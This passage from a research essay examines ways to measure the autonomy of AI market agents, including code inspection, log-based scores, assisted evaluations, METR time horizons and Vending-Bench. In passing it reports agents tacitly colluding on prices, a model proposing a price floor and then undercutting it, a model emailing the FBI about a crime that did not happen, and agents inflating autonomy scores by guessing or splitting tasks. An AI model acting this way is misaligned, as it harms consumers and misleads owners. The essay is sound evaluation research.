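| Language-model pricing agents | No | Roughly, for models that someone has tested | Yes |

**Specification** is the easiest to check, because an evaluator can read the code and the prompt. It rightly excludes the Monday script and the trading programs that Lee and colleagues describe, but it doesn't exclude accidents. Nobody at Knight Capital planned to buy billions of dollars of unwanted shares, and the faulty program that bought them hadn't decided to either. So the absence of a specified strategy is necessary but not sufficient for the decision to be the agent's.

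**Prediction** depends too much on who is predicting. High prices might have surprised a programmer who used Q-learning in 2015, while one who has read Calvano and colleagues would expect them. The program is the same, so the paper's publication can't have made it less autonomous. People also make decisions that others can predict. A greengrocer's customers may know she will mark down the strawberries at closing time, but she still decides to do it.

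This test is more useful for deciding whom to blame. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the reply was no. Several sellers could get the same reassurance, use the same model in good faith and end up with high prices that none of them expected.

**Sensitivity to the prompt** is the only one of the three that requires an experiment, which makes it more informative but not easy to interpret. Responding to a prompt doesn't rule out autonomy, since a good employee also changes her prices when her boss asks for more sales. An agent that ignored its prompt completely would be useless to its principal and no more autonomous. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no detectable effect, but this doesn't show that the agents chose their own tactics, because the choice of model still affected the results.

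A better version of this test would vary every important choice that people made and report how much each one changes the result. Garra's figures illustrate this. The competitive and monopoly prices differ by 0.45. In the runs behind the table above, switching to the second prompt lowered the average price by 0.33, the penalty lowered it by 0.22 and the extra seller lowered it by 0.41. Part of the last drop is ordinary competition, because a third seller also lowers the competitive price by about 0.09. The choice of model also affects the price. With the second prompt, the average was 1.69 for GPT-4 and below 1.47 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

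These effects can't be added together, and each treatment had only seven runs. But each effect is large compared with 0.45, so it is hard to argue that the agents were the primary source of the general price level. They were the source of the individual prices, since no person picked 1.73 in any particular round. An evaluator who applies the criterion therefore has to say which decision it concerns.

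It also helps to identify which people influenced the behaviour. A merchant writes the prompt, the operator of the marketplace sets its rules, and an AI company trains the model. Fish and colleagues say it is still unknown what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars, so even the AI company may not know what it contributed. The merchant may have contributed almost nothing except the instruction to make a profit.

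I think a defender of the agents could rightly object that requiring a strategy with no outside causes would disqualify everyone. Upbringing, training and incentives shape human shopkeepers too, and we still treat the prices they set as their own decisions.

 

Designers have a kind of control over an agent that employers don't have over staff, because they can run the same agent many times with one sentence changed and keep the version they like. If a designer tries ten prompts and keeps the one that produces the highest prices, the designer has chosen high prices, even if no prompt mentions them. That isn't true of a designer who wrote one prompt and never tested it. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the final prompt, so they should ask how many versions people tried and what they were selecting for.

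### Agents that share a model

Even if agents each make their own decisions, those decisions may not be independent of one another. Suppose twenty owners each run a copy of the bicycle agent on the same model, and all twenty copies consult the same online price guide. If the guide overstates the value of touring bicycles by $40, all twenty agents overpay because of the same error, even though nobody supervises them and they never communicate. In the Project Deal run that led to real exchanges, 69 agents each had different instructions but all used the same model.

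A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If n agents estimate the same price and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, their combined estimate is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With twenty agents and a correlation of 0.1, that is about seven. With a correlation of 0.5, it is fewer than two.

Agents can behave alike without depending on a common source, just as twenty independent shopkeepers will all sell more umbrellas when it rains. To check for a common source, an evaluator can switch some of the agents to a different model or data source and see whether all the agents still behave alike.

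Keppo and colleagues similarly varied the agents in pairs of sellers. When the two agents were alike, the markup was 22%. It fell to 7% when one agent had less access to data on its competitor's past prices, and to 10% when one was told to care only about immediate profit. When an agent faced a Q-learning program, the markup was 8% if the program was still learning and 2% if it had stopped. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, with the smaller model following the larger one's lead. Using models of different sizes may therefore add little diversity.

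Different prompts may not add enough variety either. When Fish and colleagues gave one seller the first prompt and its competitor the second, both still charged more than the competitive price.

### Five variables for a whole market

Gong offers a way to describe these dependencies across a financial market. The model gives each participant a score from 0 to 1 on five variables, of which supervisory observability is one. It then defines the similarity of the participants' actions as the average correlation over all pairs:

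ρ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ corr(qᵢ, qⱼ), summed over every pair i < j

N is the number of participants, and q is each participant's action, such as the size of an order, after any approvals and limits have taken effect. Two agents that recommend the same trade may therefore act differently if a person stops one of them. Gong assumes that ρ rises when agents react to the same signals or share suppliers, and falls when their models and data differ.

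Gong's paper has no measured values for the five variables. The table gives the closest evidence from the other studies discussed so far.

| Variable | Meaning | Closest measurement elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy depth | How far an agent can act without a person | Anthropic's autonomy ratings for single tool calls |
| Heterogeneity | How much models, data, prompts and goals differ | The price experiments by Keppo and colleagues, which vary some of these |
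| Execution coupling | How far agents react to the same signals at the same time | None |
| Infrastructure concentration | How far agents rely on the same suppliers | None |
| Supervisory observability | How well supervisors can reconstruct decisions and intervene | Tests with planted errors, which cover part of it |

Gong measured how the share prices and trading volumes of 31 companies reacted to news about AI agents. Around one such event in February 2026, shares in eight companies that maintain or modernise old computer systems fell by 6.4% over three trading days, relative to a control group of software firms. Shares in sixteen financial companies that may depend on such systems fell by 2.6%. These figures show how investors expected AI agents to affect those businesses, not how any trading agent behaved, and Gong says that they don't validate the full model.

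The main warning drawn from the model is therefore still a hypothesis. Gong expects the risk to the whole market to rise disproportionately when autonomy and reliance on shared suppliers grow faster than supervision. The twenty overpaying bicycle agents illustrate why this is plausible, but nobody yet knows where on the scale from 0 to 1 the danger begins.

An exchange could calculate ρ from a few weeks of its own order records. To explain a high ρ, it would also need to know which model and data feed each trader uses. European trading rules already require firms to be able to identify the algorithm responsible for each order, so recording the model as well would be a fairly small addition.

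## Scoring autonomy from code, logs and tests

Gong's model requires an autonomy score between 0 and 1 for every trader in a market, but Gong doesn't say how to produce one. Other researchers have proposed three methods. An evaluator can read an agent's code before it runs, count events in its logs afterwards, or test how much help it needs to do a job well.

### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose scoring an agent by reading its orchestration code instead of running it. This code is the part of the harness that controls when the model runs, which tools it can use and when it must wait for a person. The method suits market agents because nobody has to risk real money or build a simulated market to score them.

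Cihon and colleagues tried the method on ten applications of AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers rated each application on five attributes and then agreed on a result. The first two attributes in the table describe the agent's impact, and the other three describe how people oversee it.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications at each level |
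|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing | Protected container | Internet and the local machine | 1, 2, 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | No maximum | 2, 5, 3 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 |
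| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 |

Many of the ratings come directly from settings in the code. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be always, terminate or never, and an inspector reads the level from that value. If the developer has set no maximum number of rounds, the application gets the top rating for orchestration.

The scheme produces five ratings, and the bicycle agent's would mostly be in the middle. It uses preset tools, keeps logs and consults its owner only about large refunds. If it runs in a protected container, only its orchestration would rate higher, because it runs with no set end. The owner could raise its spending limit from $150 to $15,000 per bicycle without changing any of these ratings. An agent with a payment tool also rates lower for actions than one that can run code, even if the payment tool could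 empty a bank account.

The raters agreed fairly well, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The low kappa for actions may overstate the disagreement, because nearly everything belonged in one category, which tends to lower kappa. But actions were also hard to rate, because developers can write their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software.

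Two of the applications show how hard it is to rate human involvement. Dream Team, which develops software, and GraphRAG, which answers questions from data, each have one sub-agent that requires a person, while the others run alone. Yet Dream Team got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement and GraphRAG got the lowest, perhaps because the person is only a fallback in Dream Team but the main source of input in GraphRAG. Even the "always" setting doesn't guarantee that a person takes part, because if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent can carry on after a delay when nobody answers.

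Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check that needs few resources, but object that it misses interactions between the user and the agent. It also requires access to the code, which the makers of commercial agents may not give to outsiders.

Code inspection is better at showing where autonomy comes from. Most of the developers kept AutoGen's default settings, although Composio's developers repeatedly overrode the default that confines code to a protected container. An inspector is therefore partly rating decisions by AutoGen's designers, who could change the autonomy of many agents by changing one default.

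### Counting tasks in the logs

A log can show whether the owner actually answered. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, calculate a score from the tasks an agent carries out. They define three ways to share a task with an outside entity, which may be a person, another agent or other software:

- **Delegation:** one entity hands over a task and expects the other to complete it independently within set boundaries.
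- **Consultation:** an entity asks for information, preferences, validation or approval before it continues, but remains responsible for the task.
- **Collaboration:** two or more entities plan or carry out the same task together.

The score uses only delegation and consultation. The evaluator counts all the tasks (N), the tasks that the agent generated itself (N_I) and the tasks on which it consulted someone (N_C), then calculates:

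Initiative Rate: IR = N_I / N

Consultation Rate: CR = N_C / N

Autonomy Score: AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The Consultation Rate measures how far the agent's work depends on decisions made outside it, which Trumpler and colleagues call decision control. The weights w₁ and w₂ can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. A company in a heavily regulated industry might set w₂ higher.

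Suppose the bicycle agent's log lists 200 tasks for one week: 100 purchases and 100 sales. The owner assigned 50 of them, such as finding a child's bicycle for a regular customer, and the agent generated the other 150. It consulted the owner about 30, which were the most expensive purchases. Its Initiative Rate is 150/200 = 0.75 and its Consultation Rate is 30/200 = 0.15. With equal weights,

AS = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.80.

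The score depends on what counts as a task. If the software records each of the agent's own 150 tasks as two, such as agreeing a price and arranging payment, the log will list 350 tasks, 300 of them generated by the agent. If the agent still consults the owner 30 times, its score rises to 0.89, although neither the agent nor the owner has done anything differently. This is a practical problem because agents often write their own task lists, and an agent that writes longer lists will appear more autonomous.

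### The beer game

Trumpler and colleagues used the beer distribution game, a supply-chain simulation, to see how the score relates to business results. A factory supplies a distributor, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. Each company decides how much to order and ship every week, and an order takes at least four weeks to arrive. Holding a unit of stock costs €1, and owing a customer a unit costs €2.

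A language model ran each company for ten simulated weeks. Trumpler and colleagues wrote five versions of the instructions, based on the user roles from operator to observer. They varied the instructions for one company at a time and gave the other three the middle version. They did 12 runs for each version at each of the four companies, 240 in total. The "user" was a function that approved every request.

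The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 and averaged 0.83. Most were near the top of that range, even though some instructions prohibited agents from taking any action involving judgement without the user's approval. The prompt therefore controlled autonomy only loosely.

| Company | Average cost | Estimated change in cost as the score rises from 0 to 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 |
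| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 |

Autonomy was weakly linked to cost. More autonomous agents tended to have lower costs upstream, at the factory and distributor, and higher costs downstream, at the wholesaler and retailer. An increase of 0.1 in the autonomy score was associated with costs about €21 lower for the distributor and €7 higher for the retailer.

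Only the distributor's and retailer's trends met the usual cut-off of 0.05, and neither met the 0.0125 that a strict correction for testing four companies would require. A combined analysis supports the pattern somewhat better. In that analysis, the estimated change in cost rose by about €110 with each step from the factory towards the customer (p = 0.015).

Trumpler and colleagues suggest that upstream companies benefit from autonomous planning because they face more uncertainty. Small changes in what customers buy can become large swings in the orders that reach the factory, an effect called the bullwhip effect. Downstream companies are closer to customers and may need tighter human oversight to avoid overreacting.

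The experiment can't support the part about oversight, because a function that approves everything can't correct an overreaction. The loss of human judgement therefore didn't cause the rise in the retailer's costs. The agents also performed badly. Their instructions set a service level of at least 95%, but the retailer's fill rate, the share of demand it met, averaged 29%. More competent agents might produce a different pattern. The results still support a narrower claim by Trumpler and colleagues, that greater autonomy doesn't necessarily improve performance.

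### Two agents with the same score

Suppose the owner of a second bicycle agent assigns it 80 tasks on Monday morning and then goes on holiday. The agent generates another 120 tasks and consults nobody. Its Initiative Rate is 0.60 and its Consultation Rate is zero, so with equal weights its score is also 0.80. Both agents spend $8,000 on bicycles that week.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
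| Tasks it generated | 150 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Tasks on which it consulted its owner | 30 | 0 |
| Spending its owner approved | $4,000 | $0 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Score with 80% of the weight on initiative | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Score with 20% of the weight on initiative | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The first owner could have refused half of the week's spending, while the second could have refused none of it. The two agents score the same because the second agent's lower initiative exactly offsets its lack of consultation. Changing the weights would give them different scores, and the choice of weights determines which agent appears more autonomous. Trumpler and colleagues don't state which weights they used in the beer game, so nobody can safely compare their scores with another system's.

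Reporting the two rates separately would help, but not enough. If the first agent had asked its owner 30 questions about the wording of advertisements, both of its rates would be the same, but its owner would have approved no spending.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a language model to read a transcript of the agent's work and rate its autonomy. Essential questions about facts that only the user knows don't lower the rating, but it drops when the user has to steer the agent unnecessarily. For example, an agent can ask its owner for a delivery address without getting a lower rating, but it gets one if the owner has to say that it has chosen the wrong bicycle again. As with Anthropic's ratings of tool calls, the result depends on a model's judgement.

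### When the adviser is another AI

Suppose the first agent asks a separate pricing model, instead of its owner, about the 30 expensive purchases. Its score remains 0.80 because these still count as consultations: the outside entity can be an AI. If only consultations with people counted, the score would be 0.875. If another program had also assigned the 50 tasks, the agent would still score 0.80, even though no person took part in any of the 200.

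This makes the score a poor measure of human involvement, though it suits Trumpler and colleagues' purpose of tracking how responsibility is distributed across a system. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes two simpler measures that count only a supervisor's interventions, including approvals and corrections. One is the share of tasks in which a supervisor stepped in, and the other is the number of interventions per step. If the first agent takes 4,000 steps to complete its 200 tasks and the owner intervenes 30 times, that is about one intervention for every 133 steps. An evaluator can record consultations with other AI systems separately.

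### Testing how much help an agent needs

The log can't show how the first agent would have performed without its owner's 30 answers. Feng and colleagues propose a test for this, which they call an assisted evaluation. It measures the least human involvement with which an agent can reach a required standard:

1. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a threshold T, such as good decisions on 90% of purchases.
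2. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is at Level 5, where the user is an observer.
3. If it falls short, it tries again with a helper who only resolves obstacles, for instance by approving or refusing an action (Level 4).
4. Each further round adds more help: advice and preferences (Level 3), then shared work (Level 2), then direct control (Level 1).
5. When the agent reaches T, the evaluator uses the helper's record of what they did to assign a level.

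This can take five rounds. For the bicycle agent, five rounds of 100 real purchases at $80 each would cost $40,000 in stock, so a simulated market would be more practical. Feng and colleagues suggest saving time by starting at the level the evaluator expects of the agent, then giving it less help if it passes and more if it fails.

The result depends heavily on the threshold T. Suppose the bicycle agent makes good decisions on 82% of purchases when it acts alone, 91% with approvals and 97% with advice. It is at Level 5 if T is 80%, Level 4 if T is 90% and Level 3 if T is 95%. A level from this test means little unless the evaluator also reports T.

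The test also may not separate an agent's capability from its design. An agent may fail without help because it misjudges bicycles, or because its harness blocks every payment until a person approves it. The helper's record should show which, since the second agent needs only approval. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) measures an agent's autonomy by its success rate on tasks of increasing complexity, but that rate measures capability.

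### Has anyone carried out an assisted evaluation?

Feng and colleagues sketched their procedure but reported no results. No published study appears to have run the whole procedure, though several studies have tested parts of it.

The simplest test compares an agent's results with and without a hint. *Memphis* (2026) tests agents on a simulated job in which they buy parts and have lamps made. A model called Sol averaged 1.0 lamps per trial alone and 9.2 with a hint about where to buy parts, who could wire them and what to use as stands. Sol did worse without the hint partly because it rejected folding stands after comparing their price with that of an electrical part instead of with its budget.

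*The Agent's First Day* (2026) used hints in several tiers. They raised the average score of GPT-4o, a much older model, from 0.24 to 0.83 on difficult workplace tasks, but the study didn't record the smallest hint that would have been enough. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) has a more precise scale of help for agents that design tests. At the first level, a person states the aim in one sentence. At the second, the person writes a detailed specification and chooses the source material, and at the third, they also give feedback while the agent works. An assisted evaluation of market agents would need a similar scale, because some helpers may give complete instructions and count them as advice.

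Feng and colleagues' helper assists on request, which assumes that the agent knows when to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, using 300 programming and database tasks. They removed several important pieces of information from each task or made them unclear, then gave the agents a tool for asking a person questions. An older language model played the person and supplied the missing information only if the question addressed it.

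OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex solved 86% of the database tasks at least once in three attempts when it had all the information from the start, but only 5.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. It asked about only 14% of the missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, but its success rate also fell, from 90.7% to 39.3%.

Models have improved greatly since those tests in spring 2026. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 now scores 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, compared with 4.3 for GPT-5.3 Codex. But an agent that rarely asks can still get a high Autonomy Score by guessing confidently, so evaluators should report an agent's consultations alongside its results. They should also run assisted evaluations both with a helper who waits for questions and with one who volunteers information.

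Trinh and colleagues' own measure also penalises asking too much. It combines precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low for agents that ask about everything, as it is for agents that never ask. For example, an agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

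In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the minimum human involvement needed. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and a rule sent its least confident answers to a human reviewer. The researchers used half of the cases to find the least review that would reach a target, then checked the rule on the other half.

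The reliability of the agent and reviewer together is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the agent's success rate on those answers and h is the reviewer's success rate on the rest. Suppose the bicycle agent makes good decisions on 90% of its purchases. If the owner reviews the 20% about which it is least confident, the agent might be right on 95% of the others. An owner who is right 90% of the time then raises the total to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 94%. If the agent's confidence gave no clue to its mistakes, the same review would leave the total at 90%.

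Agents that score almost the same without help can need very different amounts of human review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the audit questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

But no person reviewed these answers. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which is optimistic if reviewers are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were with dangerous commands. They also calculate how accurate a reviewer would have to be for the system to meet its target. An owner could compare that figure with their own record of catching planted errors.

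**A curve instead of a level.** Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, count the share of tasks that an agent completes with no more than k human interventions each:

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k interventions / all tasks

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes alone, and a curve shows how much each intervention adds to that share. On a set of office, banking and travel tasks, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% with no intervention. Another agent that used the same model but was designed to avoid unnecessary requests completed 59.1%. The curve measures how often an agent must ask but not how well people answer, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would grant each approval.

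### What all three methods miss

None of these methods fully captures the work people do to set up an agent. A code inspector can see which tools and defaults an agent has, but not how long people spent choosing them. In a log, a task counts as the agent's own even if it follows closely from a goal that a person wrote. For example, each beer-game agent started with three goals that it couldn't delete, including keeping its costs down, and the tasks it derived from them raised its Initiative Rate.

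An assisted evaluation begins after setup, so an owner could put all the help into the prompt and present the agent as needing none. For example, an agent with the *Memphis* hint in its original instructions would make about nine lamps with no help during the work, and the evaluator would give it all the credit. The evaluator needs to finalize the instructions before the first round and report how many hours people spent on them.

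These methods barely measure who controls the agent's infrastructure. The environment rating in code inspection covers what the agent can reach, but not who can cut off its server or bank account. Neither the log score nor the assisted evaluation would change if the bicycle agent began paying its own hosting bill, even though it would then depend less on its owner. A trial without the owner's support, like the one suggested for agents such as Truth Terminal, would show the difference.

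### One score or a profile

A single number is easy to compare and to put in a rule. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' five levels to set stricter governance for agents at higher levels. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would also state one level, the highest at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit evidence of the agent's behaviour, and an independent body would test it before issuing the certificate. A shop could then decide, without studying the agent's logs, whether to admit it.

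A single number also works fairly well for tracking the same agent over time, even if it doesn't mean much in absolute terms. If the bicycle agent's score rises from 0.80 to 0.90 while the weights and the way tasks are recorded stay the same, its owner has good reason to find out what changed.

It is much less useful for comparing different agents, as the two bicycle agents show. The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which covers agents in chemistry, recommends reporting a level together with a rate:

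R_H = mandatory human approvals / consequential decisions

Two agents at the same level can have very different rates. Counting only consequential decisions also means that an agent can't lower its rate by splitting trivial tasks. If 40 of the first bicycle agent's purchases are large enough to be consequential and its owner must approve 30 of them, R_H is 75%, although the owner is involved in only 15% of all its tasks.

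Autonomy also varies between kinds of work, as with the bicycle agent's purchases and refunds. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on building the language model of that name, rates AI's autonomy separately for 11 categories of task in that work, such as cleaning data and evaluating the model. It warns that autonomy in a narrow subtask doesn't imply autonomy across the whole category.

Keeping the details behind an autonomy score also helps accident investigators, because a single score wouldn't help them find out why nobody intervened. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that two major databases of AI incidents don't record the agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed or whether anyone could undo the harm. When the researchers classified incidents themselves, 54 of the 60 in which nobody intervened in time involved highly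 autonomous agents. Reported incidents aren't a random sample, so this doesn't show how common such failures are.

A profile with a separate entry for each kind of human involvement is therefore better for market agents. The first bicycle agent's profile might record that its owner spent six hours on setup, approved half of its spending, read the log every evening and could stop it within 15 minutes. The profile would also list everyone who could cut off the agent's money or computers.

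A marketplace can still set a threshold on the entry that matters to it. For example, it could exclude agents that may spend more than $1,000 between human approvals. Both bicycle agents score 0.80, but the second would fail that test in its first week, while the first could pass if its owner added a suitable spending cap.

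## Keeping the measures valid as agents improve

A profile describes an agent during the weeks when someone measured it. A year later, the bicycle agent may run on a new model, buy different bicycles and have an owner who watches it less closely. Any of these changes can alter a measure of its autonomy, and we can't tell from the measure alone which one did.

### One reading with several causes

Suppose the owner corrected the agent on 30 of every 100 purchases last year and on only 10 this year. Last year half the bicycles were city bikes, which the agent misjudged 12% of the time, and half were vintage racing bikes, which it misjudged 60% of the time. The table gives three invented explanations for the drop.

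| | Agent's mistakes per 100 purchases | Corrected by the owner | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| This year, with a better agent | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| This year, buying only city bikes | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| This year, with a less attentive owner | 36 | 10 | 26 |

A better agent and an easier mix of bicycles give identical results. To tell them apart, the owner can test this year's agent on last year's mix. If the agent hasn't improved, it will make 36 mistakes again. Corrections also fall when the owner pays less attention, but then the owner misses 26 mistakes instead of 6. The owner doesn't know about the missed mistakes, so an evaluator has to plant errors or recheck a sample of purchases.

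The work can also get harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers give agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents succeed more often. If the bicycle owner also assigns harder tasks, they may correct a much better agent as often as they corrected the old one.

Running time is misleading in a different way, because it depends on the model's speed. If an old model takes 45 minutes to work through 60 listings and a new one takes 15, the agent's longest run without help falls by two-thirds, although it does the same work. Counting listings gives 60 both times. Calendar time is still worth recording, because an agent that goes a month without help has to cope with a month of changing bicycle prices, however fast its model is.

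### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure avoids the speed problem by expressing a task's difficulty as the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

To estimate the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

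p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half.

An agent with a long horizon can be dependable only on much shorter tasks. If H is 40 hours and β is 1 (an invented value), the agent has an 80% chance of success on a ten-hour task, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. The 24-minute figure is an extrapolation, since METR doesn't report 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks to measure. But a trading agent would need that kind of reliability if failing on one deal in a hundred would lose a lot of money.

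The horizon has grown very quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January 2026 that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and presents evidence from its tests of public models. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

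The trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR (2026) found that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The newest task set includes much longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation. It also found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

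A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Why a week-long horizon isn't a week of autonomy

METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person a week may take an agent a day or less. The horizon also doesn't depend on what the agent's principal permits. If the bicycle owner must approve every payment, an agent with a 40-hour horizon still stops at each one.

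METR also doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. If a person needs 20 minutes to find and buy a bicycle, then 100 purchases a week are 100 tasks of 20 minutes, even if the agent works all week without help. The long task in such a business is keeping track of what has happened, for instance by noticing in June that a seller's bicycles have been coming back for repair since April. Luna failed at this kind of task when it forgot the attendance policy.

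METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, because they are self-contained and a program can check the answers to most of them. The November update added a few tasks that require judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR could use. According to Faisal, METR's staff found none of the models' designs good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

The gap may be larger in ordinary use. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam calculated horizons from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own staff's tasks. At an 80% success rate, Naam's estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly 5 and 11 hours. The size of the gap is uncertain because staff may give agents unusually awkward tasks. But a company that used METR's figure to decide how long to leave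 an agent alone could leave it for far too long.

Agents' success rates also vary a lot between tasks within one company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models). An evaluator should therefore measure buying, selling and refunds separately, even when one agent does all of them.

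### A simulated year of selling snacks

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench comes much closer to a market agent's job. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a long period, and its score is the money it has at the end. In early runs, models lost track of what they were doing over thousands of steps. Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* recounts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed the FBI about a cybercrime that hadn't happened while its profits were falling.

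The second version lasts a simulated year, in which the model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The business starts with $500. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, it pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, notes that each model's score is an average of five runs. Nobody helps the model during a run, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. At ten seconds per message, a run would take less than 17 hours, so the test measures consistency over many decisions more than endurance over real time.

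Futurism reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 therefore didn't need a person to keep it solvent, but a person with a better plan could have added far more money than it made alone.

Andon Labs also runs a version in which models compete. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in results from August 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $8,000, because competing machines take one another's customers. The models also began to coordinate their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it.

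Price-fixing between competitors is illegal in most countries, so a real owner would have to prevent it. A score based only on the final balance can reward a model for behaviour that needs more supervision. The simulation also leaves out physical work. When Andon Labs put agents in charge of seven real machines, the company offered help with ordering and restocking for a fee, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

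### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do paid work that someone commissioned. According to Qu and colleagues, its projects come from the freelance site Upwork, in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. An agent succeeds only if it delivers the whole project. The 2.5% success rate from 2025 is now mainly of historical interest.

At that rate, an agent that attempts 40 projects finishes one. If checking each takes 15 minutes, its principal spends ten hours finding the one they can deliver, and people still have to do the other 39. If the rate were 50%, the same ten hours of checking would find 20 usable projects. The work left for people falls steeply as the success rate rises, but the principal has to check every project until they can trust that the agent's failures are rare or obvious.

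More recent tests on office work suggest that people still have plenty to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes testing six models in November 2026 on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Work below that standard can still be useful, and how much human help an agent needs depends on whether an employee can fix its work in five minutes or has to start again.

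### Three measures that hold other things fixed

A fair comparison between last year's agent and this year's must hold the work, its quality and the owner's attention constant. The three measures below are new proposals, and nobody has yet validated them on a deployed agent.

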